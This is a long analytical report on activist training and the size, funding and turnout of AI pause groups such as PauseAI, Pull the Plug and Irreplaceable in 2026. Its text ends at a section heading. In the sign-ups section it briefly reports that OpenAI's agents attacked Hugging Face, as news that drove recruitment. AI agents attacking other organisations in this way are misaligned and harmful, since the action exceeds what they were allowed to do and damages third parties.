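An earlier brief, USIP (2016), looked at four successful movements. It calls training "key" to Otpor, which grew from a few students to 80,000 people, but says researchers had studied the strategic value of training relatively little. Looking only at successes leaves out failures such as Belarus, which makes training seem more powerful than it is.

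Nashville is the clearest American case of trained protesters winning something specific. According to *Making of a Movement* (Cornfield, Coley and colleagues, 2021), the city's protests had ended segregation in downtown public accommodations by 1962, two years before the Civil Rights Act. Researchers would need to know how quickly similar cities changed without trained protesters before crediting the workshops with this.

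The Sierra Club studies measure political presence and public recognition rather than victories. Han, Andrews and colleagues, in *The Relationship of Leadership Quality to the Political Presence of Civic Associations*, found that among 226 local organizations, those with more skilled and committed leaders had more political presence. Andrews and colleagues measured public recognition, meaning how much officials, reporters and the public turn to a group for its views or support. Recognition was much higher for groups in politically friendly places and for groups that lobbied and held public events.

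Support activities were also associated with more recognition, but the article's text and table are inconsistent about whether the association remains significant after controlling for lobbying and other programs. In any case, a city council can recognize a group by consulting it and still vote against its position.

These studies don't show that a course increases a movement's chance of winning, though skilled leaders may win more often. Winning a law or a change of government also depends on elections, allies and events that trainers don't control, so any effect of training on these outcomes would be harder to detect than an effect on attendance at meetings.

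### The movement metrics project

Engler, Sophie Lasoff and Daniela Lapidous tried to measure what Momentum taught, with a grant from Open Philanthropy. Movement Metrics Research's *Measuring participation in social movements* lists possible measures of active support, including protests, the growth of organizations, votes, doors knocked on and money raised. The team then decided to concentrate on passive support because opinion polls and news reports are public, whereas attendance lists usually belong to the organizations that keep them. This left out most of what a training institute needs to know, such as how many people who came to a protest were still going to meetings six months later.

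Occupy Wall Street was one of the project's test cases. Movement Metrics Research's *Active support for Occupy Wall Street* compared arrests with mentions on national television news. Arrests first jumped on October 1, 2011, and mentions jumped four days later. But when police arrested more than 400 people in Oakland in January 2012, mentions did not surge, so more sacrifice does not always bring more attention. By then the protests were months old, and journalists may have stopped treating arrests as news.

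The same page suggests counting new organizations that form around an issue. These are a better sign of absorption than news coverage, since somebody has to do the work of starting them. The count could still mislead, because activists may start a new group after quarreling with the old one.

To measure passive support, Movement Metrics Research's *Passive support for Occupy Wall Street* recommends looking at polls, the amount of news coverage and how journalists frame the movement. It calls changing public opinion "a complicated goal" to measure. Pew Research Center's *Public Divided Over Occupy Wall Street Movement*, a poll from autumn 2011, shows the difficulty. It found that 39 percent of Americans supported Occupy and 35 percent opposed it, while 32 percent supported the conservative Tea Party movement and 44 percent opposed it.

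Occupy had begun only the month before, so nobody could compare this figure with an earlier one. Many of its supporters probably worried about inequality before it began. Occupy collapsed within months despite having more supporters than opponents, which shows that passive support is a poor guide to whether a movement will last.

According to Movement Metrics Research's *The Momentum Organizing Model*, the project applied the same two categories to Black Lives Matter, the 2006 immigrant rights marches and the DREAM Act campaign. Its material on Black Lives Matter includes a case study of #ByeAnita, a campaign to vote a Chicago prosecutor out of office. An election gives a much clearer result than a poll, but opinion about the police can change sharply after a killing, whether or not the local organizers are trained. To isolate the effect of training, the team would have needed to compare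 trained and untrained groups facing the same events.

The project gives movements a useful list of things to count and funders a way to notice changes in public opinion, but it can't show that Momentum's training caused those changes.

### A better test

Martin and Sørensen noted in *Investigating nonviolent action by experimental testing* (2017) that researchers had not yet used experiments systematically in this field. When Chenoweth and Stephan wrote their study, USIP was running randomized trials of its courses in Tunisia, Nicaragua and Sudan, with local activists and trainers helping to design them. Such trials raise ethical problems because activists who don't get a course on avoiding violence may be in more danger.

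The Nonviolent Action Trainers Network's more recent *Trainer Research Summary* (2025) draws on surveys and interviews with trainers. Trainers are well placed to describe how they work and what they need, but they can't say what their students would have done without the training.

An American institute with more applicants than places could run a trial cheaply. It would choose trainees by lottery, offer the other applicants a place the following year, and count how often people in both groups came to meetings in between. Counting attendance is better than asking people about it, and USIP (2024) advises readers of such research to check whether it observed real behavior or relied on people's own reports. The trial would need more than 300 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 65 to 75 percent in the share who stay active. Momentum was training about 300 people a year in 2019,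 so it could have run such a trial in a year or two if enough people had applied.

The institute would also have to keep the training from spreading to the comparison group, because trainees go home and teach their friends, as Lawson's students did. It could do this by drawing lots among chapters instead of individuals, so that members of the same chapter all get the course or all wait, but the trial would then need more people.

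Researchers would learn little about starting a mass movement from even a good trial of this kind, because success is so rare. Suppose training raised a founding team's chance of success from one in a hundred to one in twenty. Researchers would need roughly 250 to 300 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and several years to see which teams grew. Momentum worked with only a handful of founding teams in its first five years.

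## How large and how well trained are AI pause groups in 2026?

The largest AI pause marches of 2026 drew a few hundred people each. PauseAI and PauseAI US, a separate organization, train organizers mostly at events that last a few days. Several of the most experienced activists learned their methods in the climate movement. In August, veterans of Sunrise and 350.org helped launch a better-connected American group called Irreplaceable.

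### Turnout

| Date in 2026 | Event | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | March in London | About 300 at the peak | Press estimate |
| February | The same march plus an assembly afterward | 500 over the day | Pull the Plug, one of the organizers |
| March | March in San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Michaël Trazzi, the organizer |
| July 11 | March in San Francisco | About 400 | Press report |
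| August 10 | Student protest at OpenAI's Washington office | More than 30 | Press report |
| August 31 | Rally in Prague | A few dozen at most | Reporter's estimate |
| October 20 | Rally at OpenAI in San Francisco, part of a national walkout | About two dozen | Press report |

The lower London figure is better for comparing with other marches because the higher one includes people who came only for the discussion afterward. PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought roughly equal numbers, so PauseAI may have supplied about 150 of the marchers. That would still be clearly more than the few dozen people who, according to Transformer, attended a PauseAI protest in the city the previous summer.

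Turnout estimates for the March protest in San Francisco vary more. Trazzi, who leads Stop the AI Race, claimed nearly 200 marchers. A participant's account, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, implies about 150. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd between a few dozen and a couple hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

By July the group could bring out about 400 people, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). The protesters wanted the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others did. Many also complained about rents, job cuts and the environment, which may partly explain why the crowd was larger.

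PauseAI's Czech branch did much worse with its rally in Prague. The student organizers hoped for at least 500 people, but Lupa.cz's *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon* estimated a few dozen at most. Still, an earlier rally had drawn only eight. Badly prepared speeches drove some listeners away, and supporters from Brno arrived about an hour late because a signaling failure had delayed their train. The reporter thought the Czech public had almost no interest in the subject.

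PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. It imagines a million people marching in London after an AI disaster. At the estimated rate, growing from 300 marchers to a million would take almost seven years, so the plan depends on a trigger event that brings people in much faster.

### The October walkout

On October 20 Irreplaceable held a "National Walkout to Freeze AI." Activists rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). About two dozen came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, far fewer than marched in July. But the walkout was on a Tuesday, when many people were at work or in class, while the July march was on a Saturday.

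Local reports on the walkouts for an AI freeze describe the speeches better than the size of the crowds. Organizers in Boston expected students from seven universities, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reported that "some students" walked out at Northeastern University on the day and that the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association spoke at the State House. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* covered three Colorado events but gave no crowd counts.

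If each of the 50 sites had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been 1,200, more than at any protest in the table, though split among many small gatherings. This is only a guess, since San Francisco may not have been typical.

The protesters also had different reasons for coming. At Florida A&M University, students organizing with the racial justice group Dream Defenders were most worried about AI surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. The Denver organizer wanted a state moratorium and limits on data centers. In Golden, a student talked about cheating and computer science graduates who can't find work. They could all support a freeze, but many would probably accept less than a halt to the most advanced systems.

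### Sign-ups

PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups grew much faster than its protests. Weekly sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They reached 681 in the September week when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI organized protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, so some of the newcomers could join one right away. The sign-up figures come from a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished.

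Signing up with PauseAI only involves filling in a form. PauseAI says it then invites the newcomer to its server on Discord, a chat platform. Experienced volunteers next make contact by email or private message and suggest teams that need help. Newcomers formally become volunteers once they have found a team, committed some time and signed an agreement.

This is a system for what Momentum called absorption, but none of its six steps is a training course. Messaging people individually also takes a lot of time. If a volunteer spent half an hour on each of the 681 people, that would take about 340 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Sunrise's Los Angeles hub had the same problem and switched to group welcome calls.

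A surge this size is also more manageable than it sounds. PauseAI has groups in 17 countries, so an even split would give each country about 40 new people. One experienced trainer could teach that many in a weekend, but each country would need such a trainer.

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI Global's chief executive, said many existing volunteers had also decided to give much more time. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, noticed the change while handing out flyers outside a London subway station, where people came up to talk to him every few minutes. Some worried about what AI was doing to schoolchildren's thinking or about sloppy work at the office, while younger people were more likely to mention AI "killing everyone."

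Campaigns against data centers have grown quickly too. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a 100-year-old countryside charity, grew from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centers in Scotland. Its supporters file information requests and study cooling systems. They have a local building to oppose and a planning authority to pressure, which a campaign for a worldwide pause usually lacks.

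### Money and staff

PauseAI Global coordinates national chapters and gives new ones their first funding. PauseAI listed six people on its leadership team in February 2026, including directors for organizing and communications. Fournes is a mathematician and deep learning engineer, and Miller suspended a doctorate in AI safety to run the British branch.

PauseAI US is independent of the other PauseAI chapters and cooperates with them only informally. They share a name, but neither side can spend the other's money or direct its volunteers. Holly Elmore is the executive director of PauseAI US, and Felix De Simone runs its organizing. It had about 30 local groups in 2026 and aimed for about 75 by the end of the year.

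Among AI pause groups, PauseAI UK has given the clearest account of its finances. Its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, roughly a quarter of what Momentum spent in 2019. PauseAI Global covered all of this until 2026, when it asked national chapters to become separate legal bodies and raise their own money. It said it could support the British chapter only until the end of June. Shortly before that deadline, PauseAI UK had raised about £5,000 from individuals, enough for less than three weeks at its usual spending.

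By then, PauseAI UK could tell donors that in one year it had organized an open letter to Google DeepMind signed by 63 British politicians, helped to arrange a parliamentary debate, and co-organized the February march. It had also hired a deputy director. But its leaders had spent part of the spring trying to raise money for their own wages. The group evidently survived the deadline, since it was still campaigning in October.

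Pull the Plug has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40. An anonymous person who works in the AI industry supports it. A single donor can get a group started quickly, but the group may not survive if the donor loses interest.

Irreplaceable seems to have had more money for organizers. It advertised campus organizing jobs at $2,000 a week, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. At that rate, one job would cost $104,000 a year, close to PauseAI UK's whole budget. Irreplaceable's website does not name its donors, and Protos quotes a skeptic who called it astroturfing, a paid campaign that pretends to be grassroots.

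### PauseAI's guide

Much of what PauseAI teaches is in a free online guide for local organizers. It covers how to plan a campaign, recruit volunteers, run a meeting and hold public events. A new organizer starts with a chat group and a partner, then sets a goal and works backward to the actions that might achieve it. One sample plan for persuading a member of Congress to support a treaty includes ten articles or letters in local newspapers, 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents.

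The guide recommends organizing in Hahrie Han's sense as well as mobilizing. Organizers are supposed to meet each new volunteer individually, find out why they joined and offer them a specific job. At a letter-writing workshop, volunteers draft letters to a newspaper together and comment on each other's drafts, much like the environmental group in Han's example. The guide also suggests drinks, potluck meals and game nights, because volunteers who become friends work better together.

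Its recruitment advice could keep local groups narrow. It says the best volunteers are often friends, classmates and colleagues, and it suggests contacting AI safety discussion groups and effective altruism chapters. It also mentions unions and climate groups, and includes a sample message for climate groups. A new organizer who starts with the easiest contacts will probably recruit people who resemble the existing members.

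The guide deals with two problems that troubled Sunrise and IfNotNow. If many volunteers join without knowing what they want to do, it recommends holding more individual meetings. If people lose interest, it recommends giving them more say, finding them tasks they enjoy and continuing to recruit. This advice is sensible for a group of 10 or 20, but a group that suddenly gains 200 members would also need volunteers who can train other volunteers, as IfNotNow discovered.

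PauseAI also tells local organizers to "get training" and links to more than 70 organizations around the world that offer it. Many of these organizations teach general activism and may know little about AI, and few volunteers with full-time jobs will search a list that long for a suitable course.

PauseAI UK has a simpler program for its local groups, which give a standard talk about the risks of AI, lobby local politicians, and promote national protests and arrange transport to them. As with Extinction Rebellion's talk, a volunteer can learn it once and give it to many audiences. PauseAI UK has also built an online platform that shows volunteers which projects need help and helps them move from small tasks to larger ones.

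### PauseCon

PauseCon is the name of both PauseAI's training conference and a separate event run by PauseAI US.

| Event | Participants | Program |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | About 60 volunteers from several countries | Training in organizing and communication, with talks by AI safety figures |
| Brussels, February 2026 | PauseAI organizers from several countries | Two days of workshops, then a public conference at the European Parliament |
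| Washington, 2026 (PauseAI US) | At least 60 people with meetings in Congress | Talks by local organizers, a lobbying workshop, meetings with congressional staff and a protest |

PauseAI UK credits the London event with prompting German participants to organize a petition that 150 professors signed, and another volunteer to start and pay for the conference in Brussels. Some of those who went to Brussels later met their own members of the European Parliament. Some of these people might have done the same without the conferences.

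In Washington, participants learned mainly how to lobby. PauseAI US told them to ask first for a worldwide treaty to halt the most advanced AI, to speak frankly about their fears, to stay nonviolent and to obey the law. Their other requests varied by committee. For example, they asked foreign affairs committee members for a hearing on a treaty and commerce committee members for one on domestic regulation.

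This is a basic form of the power analysis that Momentum's early courses left out. It also revealed that one group of volunteers met only with Democratic offices while Republicans controlled the committees. To correct this weakness, PauseAI US would need active members in more Republican districts, and its local groups in places such as Boise, Idaho, could help.

Local organizers also taught one another. One had recruited people waiting in line at a music festival, and others immediately planned to copy him. Another had contacted his representative's office for weeks until it agreed to help. New organizers can easily copy such methods, which they hear about from someone who has recently tried them.

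The Washington protest gave first-time activists some practice but attracted little attention from passersby. The London and Washington events together reached perhaps 120 people, while Momentum was reaching about 300 a year in 2019. PauseAI has no regular course for the many more people who joined after the news in September.

Training matters for discipline too. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer reported that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Anyone can join a public chat server, so a movement that recruits through one can't assume its members have learned its rules on nonviolence in person.

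### Careers in AI safety

People who want to study AI systems or advise governments have had more structured help than people who want to organize protests. The MATS fellowship pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Both programs pay their fellows, whereas most people at a PauseCon are volunteers with other jobs.

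Long-term mentoring is probably the more important difference. A MATS fellow gets regular advice from someone who already does the work. Staff of the Rutgers organizing program think organizers need the same kind of help after a course. But a PauseAI volunteer returning from Brussels may be the most experienced organizer in their country's chapter.

Some AI safety money now goes to public communicators. Protos reported that in August an AI safety fellowship announced 14 new "AI Safety Communicators," including Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Irreplaceable. Communicators can make more people worry about AI, but organizing those people into a local group takes a different skill.

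### Activists from other movements

Several AI protest groups have skipped part of the learning process by attracting experienced protesters. Guido Reichstadter, who co-founded Stop AI, held a two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami in 2022. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In September 2025 he sat outside Anthropic's office with a folding chair and a chalkboard and began another hunger strike, which lasted 30 days (Morgan 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*).

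Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, saw Reichstadter's hunger strike and started his own outside DeepMind in London. He later organized the San Francisco marches in March and July. Reichstadter's protest helped bring a new organizer into the movement without a training course, although a hunger strike teaches very little about running a group.

Pull the Plug draws on a larger pool of climate activists. Its founders include Frieda Lurken of Extinction Rebellion and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film. Some of its activists came from Extinction Rebellion or Just Stop Oil, which used road blockades and other disruptive protests against fossil fuels.

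In the autumn, a four-person team from the group met in a London bar to plan a protest at a technology industry dinner. Two of the activists unfurled a banner and shouted slogans while Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, filmed, and the group posted the video on Instagram. Emma had never taken direct action before, and she learned the tactic by working with people who had used it, including a former climate protester and someone with experience of the anti-nuclear movement.

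Another member of Pull the Plug stood on a chair at an AI conference in September and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. A few weeks later, the group had about 300 members. If one in 500 of the people who liked the speech had joined, the group would have doubled. Momentum's founders would have asked how the video told viewers to get involved.

PauseAI doesn't want all of this experience. Fournes calls disruptive direct action "extremely counterproductive" because he expects it to turn the public against the movement and help AI companies portray activists as criminals. Pull the Plug and PauseAI can march together, but anyone teaching a course to both groups would have to avoid the subject of disruptive action or admit that the evidence on it is disputed.

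Sunrise has itself begun to train students to protest against AI companies. In August 2026 it worked with QuitGPT, which campaigns against ChatGPT, and the Young Democratic Socialists of America to teach students how to organize on campus. More than 30 students then protested at OpenAI's lobbying office, where police arrested 13 by Sunrise's count, according to Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026). The course was about technology companies that support authoritarian politics, and many of the students may have cared more about jobs or campaign donations than about a pause.

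### Irreplaceable

Irreplaceable launched on August 28, 2026. According to KQED, its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners such as Sunrise, the Women's March, National Nurses United, Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. These organizations already have members and staff, so Irreplaceable could hold events in dozens of places less than eight weeks after its launch. Sunrise, which started without partners of this size, took about a year and a half to become nationally known.

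The partners' members may stay loyal to their own organizations. A student who came to the walkout through Dream Defenders is likely to go back to it. To build its own movement, Irreplaceable would have to collect people's contact details and offer them local teams to join, as Sunrise did after its 2018 sit-in.

Irreplaceable demands "a say," "a stake" and "a slowdown." By these it means public control over how AI is used, a share in its economic benefits, and a bar on systems that could threaten human survival. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out how it hopes to get there:

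- In 2026 it will recruit people who are already angry about data centers, electricity bills, layoffs or AI's effects on children.
- In 2027 it will agree on federal policies with unions, parents, teachers, nurses, faith leaders and climate groups.
- In 2028 it will press every candidate for office to support its three demands.
- In 2029 it will push a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days.
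- By January 1, 2030, it wants binding rules on AI companies to be in force.

The plan looks a lot like Sunrise's original one. Both start with recruitment, build up to a presidential election, and then call for pushing for a law in the new government's first months. Irreplaceable also plans to settle its policies with allies before the election, which could help it avoid some of the arguments Sunrise had in 2020 over what the Green New Deal meant. The term "slowdown" is just as open to interpretation, especially since the walkout demanded a freeze.

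A similar plan is weak evidence that Momentum was involved, because any group that wanted a federal law would plan around the 2028 election. Neither Irreplaceable's plan nor Protos' report mentions Momentum or Ayni. People who came from Sunrise would probably have brought some of Momentum's methods with them, but a direct role for Momentum's or Ayni's trainers is unproven.

The role of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is better documented. Protos reports that the fellowship's founder said Irreplaceable began there, and that Ornstein worked for both organizations. The Center also helped start Humans First, which calls itself conservative and opposes new data centers. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) cites an NBC report that the Center lent Humans First its startup money, and a Fox News report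 that the Center's staff were the group's first listed employees.

Townhall and Protos are hostile to these campaigns, but the facts they report suggest that the Center has done part of what a movement incubator does. It has supplied people and money to new organizations aimed at different parts of the public. Momentum's founders also taught their teams how to absorb and train recruits, and it isn't clear that the Center does that. Humans First had promised huge protests for July 18, but footage from five of them showed sparse crowds, according to the Fox review. A hostile outlet could have picked the emptiest sites, but the launch's ample funding evidently didn't guarantee large crowds.

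AI pause activists have more help than they did a year earlier. They can learn from experienced climate organizers, and Sunrise has trained some students for protests against AI companies. But they have no permanent school of their own and still depend on short conferences, borrowed staff and other movements' courses. Irreplaceable's paid campus organizers, who were each supposed to coordinate about a dozen colleges, could have provided some continuity, but by November Irreplaceable was no longer actively hiring for any role.

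## Does the lack of training infrastructure keep AI pause activism small?

A lack of training probably keeps AI pause groups smaller than they could be, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they are small. There is better evidence that most people who want AI development to slow down care more about other issues. A shortage of money also holds the groups back, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the lack of training, because PauseAI would spend much of any new money on organizers.

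The claim to test is that AI pause groups would be larger, with the same money and public concern, if training institutes had prepared their founders and helped them absorb recruits. Four other explanations could account for their small size.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Many people sign up after alarming news but few become active, and groups with experienced organizers grow faster | Suggestive, but nobody has published figures on who stayed |
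| Too little money | Organizers work unpaid or leave, and richer groups draw bigger crowds | Strong that the groups are poor, mixed on whether money brings crowds |
| Concern that is wide but not urgent | Polls show agreement without priority, and sign-ups follow the news | Strong |
| A field that prefers experts and insiders | Money and talent go to research and policy work | Strong up to 2025, weaker since |
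| An issue that is hard to campaign on | Groups with broader or more local demands grow faster | Moderate |

### Wide concern, low priority

Nearly eight in ten Americans favor slowing or stopping AI development, according to a national poll that the blogger thezvi cites in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi also quotes, reported that 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80 percent said the same about widespread job losses within ten years. But AI ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues Shor listed by importance to voters, about level with crime. Shor gave these results in brief social media posts, so outsiders can't easily check the question wording.

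*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes the same gap in the United States, Europe and Australia, where large majorities think AI is advancing dangerously fast but the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them." PauseAI partly agrees. Its *Theory of Change* denies that a lack of public support is the problem and names three obstacles: competition between companies and countries, a lack of urgency, and the difficulty of really believing in a catastrophe.

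If low urgency is the problem, sign-ups should rise when frightening news makes AI seem more urgent, and they did. In mid-2026 about 200 people a month, or roughly 50 a week, applied to volunteer, according to PauseAI's da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Applications doubled after the attack on Hugging Face and reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning. Shor found that AI's importance to voters grew as much in one week around that time as in the previous year. PauseAI caused neither event, and nothing suggests that its training improved in September.

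The newcomers still needed a group to join. Social Change Lab argued in Waging Nonviolence that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist. PauseAI had a form for people to fill in and protests for them to attend, so it could make some use of the news. Without PauseAI, many of the 681 might not have acted on their worry.

The low priority voters give AI can't fully explain why the movement is small, because a movement needs only a small minority of the people who agree with it. If one in 10,000 of the American adults who want AI slowed or stopped came to a march, it would draw about 20,000 people. Sunrise started dozens of hubs when most Americans had never heard of the Green New Deal. A ranking of 39 issues shows what the average voter cares about, but a movement depends far more on how many people care intensely, which no poll cited in the debate measures.

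### What happened to the recruits

Nobody has published how many of September's recruits stayed, and PauseAI may not know. Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI first got real participation numbers when it introduced an online tool for emailing politicians. In mid-2026 it was still setting up a database to log contacts and responses.

Turnout is a rough substitute. About 400 people joined Stop the AI Race's San Francisco march on July 11, before the public had heard of the attack on Hugging Face. About 150 came to the group's rally outside OpenAI on November 14, after a summer and autumn of alarming news, according to an AFP report in enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. In London, PauseAI UK's marches drew more than 300 people in February and hundreds in the autumn, Yeni Şafak reported. PauseAI's weekly sign-ups had at one point risen more than tenfold, but the crowds had not clearly grown.

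This gap between sign-ups and crowds is the best evidence that poor absorption keeps the movement small, but it would also appear if most of the people who filled in the form were never very keen. The comparison is also crude, because Stop the AI Race doesn't recruit through PauseAI's form and had announced rallies in about 20 cities for November, while many people at its July march were protesting about rents and jobs. The London crowd could have grown without anyone noticing. If a fifth of the 681 lived in Britain and half of those marched, they would have added about 70 people to a crowd that reporters counted only in hundreds.

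PauseAI could test this after the next surge by inviting a random half of the newcomers to a training within two weeks and sending the rest through the usual steps. It could then count how many from each half came to a meeting a month later. With about 340 people in each half, the test would have a good chance of detecting a rise in attendance from 5 to 11 percent.

### Do experienced organizers draw more people?

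Pull the Plug's early turnout suggests that experienced organizers help AI activism grow. The group launched in January 2026 with a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion among its leaders, and within weeks it brought about as many people to the London march as PauseAI did. But it also had other advantages, including a donor and a longer list of complaints about AI.

Irreplaceable is a less encouraging case. It had experienced founders and listed 22 partners for its October walkout, but only about two dozen people came to the San Francisco rally. Less than four weeks later, Stop the AI Race, a far smaller organization, drew about six times as many people to OpenAI. Stop the AI Race was one of the 22 partners, and KQED photographed one of its organizers speaking at the October rally, so Irreplaceable had access to some of the same activists.

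The October rally was on a Tuesday and the November one on a Saturday, which probably explains a good part of the difference. Irreplaceable was also organizing in 50 places at once and was less than eight weeks old. Sunrise, whose founders had been trained, had achieved little after a year and a half. The walkout shows that a group with experienced organizers and well-known partners can still draw a small crowd, but it doesn't prove that experienced organizers make no difference.

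Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organized before. Strength of conviction mattered less. Many AI pause volunteers have strong convictions but know few other activists. A course could give them some experience and introduce them to one another, though few AI protests are nearly as dangerous as Freedom Summer was.

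### Money

PauseAI's leaders think money is the main constraint. Da Rui and Fournes say that since 2023 it has built groups in more than 15 countries and spent less than $600,000. Momentum spent more than twice that in 2024 alone. In mid-2026 PauseAI had enough money to last until October. Newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in, although some chapters had room.

They set out what PauseAI would do with three different budgets:

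| Annual budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two training conferences a year |
| About $1 million | Two regional organizers, an operations director, a policy director, a fundraiser, larger conferences and more help for new chapters |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organizers, lobbyists in key countries, a content team, paid advertising and roughly ten times as much money for chapters |

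Much of this money would pay for people to recruit and teach volunteers, so if PauseAI is right about what it needs, lacking money partly means lacking training. Fournes wrote that he was more than 80 percent confident that with ten times the resources, PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. He was asking for donations at the time, and no group in the field has yet tested such a forecast.

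Vael Gates, who founded a protest and advocacy group, agrees in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that donors have badly neglected such groups, and thinks money would help most if it arrived within weeks. Organizations that are always short of money can become too cautious to try anything ambitious. But Gates says it takes time to turn money into results. Most of the groups wrote their own descriptions for the article, and nobody independently verified them.

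The AI safety field as a whole has money. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving offered new technical and infrastructure projects up to $20 million each to build an organization, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. A $20 million grant would be more than 30 times what PauseAI had spent in three years.

More money may be coming. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies, many of whom care about safety, to become very rich when their companies go public. He worries that Washington has only a handful of advocacy groups able to use their donations, and that spending too much too narrowly would arouse suspicion and help opponents organize. He is writing about lobbying and elections, but a protest group with a sudden $10 million and few trained organizers could have the same trouble. Humans First had ample startup money, but its July protests looked sparse.

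The evidence that AI pause groups lack money is therefore very strong. It is much less clear that money alone would fill the streets.

### Can money buy time?

Training costs little compared with a national campaign. Open Philanthropy gave Ayni about $1.24 million over more than five years. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds backing candidates friendly to the AI industry, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. Donors could easily fund an institute for AI activists, but experienced teachers would be harder to find.

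Sunrise took four years to get from its founders' first training to its famous sit-in, and money could have shortened some parts of that time more than others. Salaries would have let the founders plan full time, and more volunteers could have lived in the shared houses. But the founders also spent those years finishing college, waiting for elections and trying tactics that didn't work. Extinction Rebellion's founders needed two years even though they could read about Momentum's method in books. Perhaps a well-funded AI team with an experienced coach could prepare in a year, but it would still have to wait for an event that brought people in.

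Borrowing organizers is faster, as Irreplaceable showed when it relied on its partners for the October walkout. PauseAI says it has deliberately hired people with experience of building movements. In August 2026 WeMove Europe, an established campaign group, started *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!*, a petition for a temporary pause on the most powerful AI systems. The petition reached people already on WeMove Europe's lists, so PauseAI did not have to find them first.

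Borrowed organizers have other commitments, though. Sunrise's members turned away from their own climate campaign in 2025 because they were more worried about President Trump, and they could drop AI just as quickly. Borrowed organizers may also want to use tactics that an AI group forbids. PauseAI, for example, rejects the disruptive protests in which many British climate activists got their experience. Borrowing can supply trainers for the next year or two, but an AI movement would eventually need organizers who put its cause first.

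### A field of insiders

People who worry about superintelligence have mostly tried to persuade governments and companies from within. Transformer credits this approach with helping to produce President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Trump later canceled the order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its law.

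Many of the first people to worry about superintelligence were reluctant to protest. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in 2024 that her protests were often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting." PauseAI still advises new organizers to approach AI safety discussion groups, whose members may be unusually hard to persuade to protest. A good training institute would push organizers to recruit elsewhere.

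In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research. Thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls it the most important open letter in years. About three times as many people signed it as marched in San Francisco that month. But to bring that many people together, the employees had to soften their demand. They asked only for the tools to slow AI down, not for anyone to use them yet, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

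This preference explains well why so little money and talent went into protest. It doesn't explain why the general public stays away, since most people have never been to an AI safety discussion group. The preference has also weakened since 2025. Even Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people in the field, now suggests joining PauseAI or Stop the AI Race.

### An issue that is hard to campaign on

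Human extinction is an abstract threat that has no victims yet. Social Change Lab contrasts this with the case of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Activists against facial recognition rallied around his case. Hollywood's writers and actors had both unions and an equally concrete grievance when they went on strike in 2023, since studios had talked about scanning performers and reusing their likenesses.

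Many people who join AI pause groups have grievances like these. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI. This is one volunteer's impression, but it fits the signs KQED reported at the October rally, such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers."

If the issue is the obstacle, groups with broader demands should grow faster. Campaigns against data centers support this, because they have recruited quickly wherever a company wants to build. Broader AI groups have had mixed results. Pull the Plug had only about 300 members by October, even with several causes to draw on. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites people to a London march on December 5, with separate groups for climate activists, trade unionists, students and others. The march is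 against misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage and for democratic control of AI. A pause is not among its demands, so even a large crowd would be weak evidence that people will march for one.

### Does Momentum's model fit AI?

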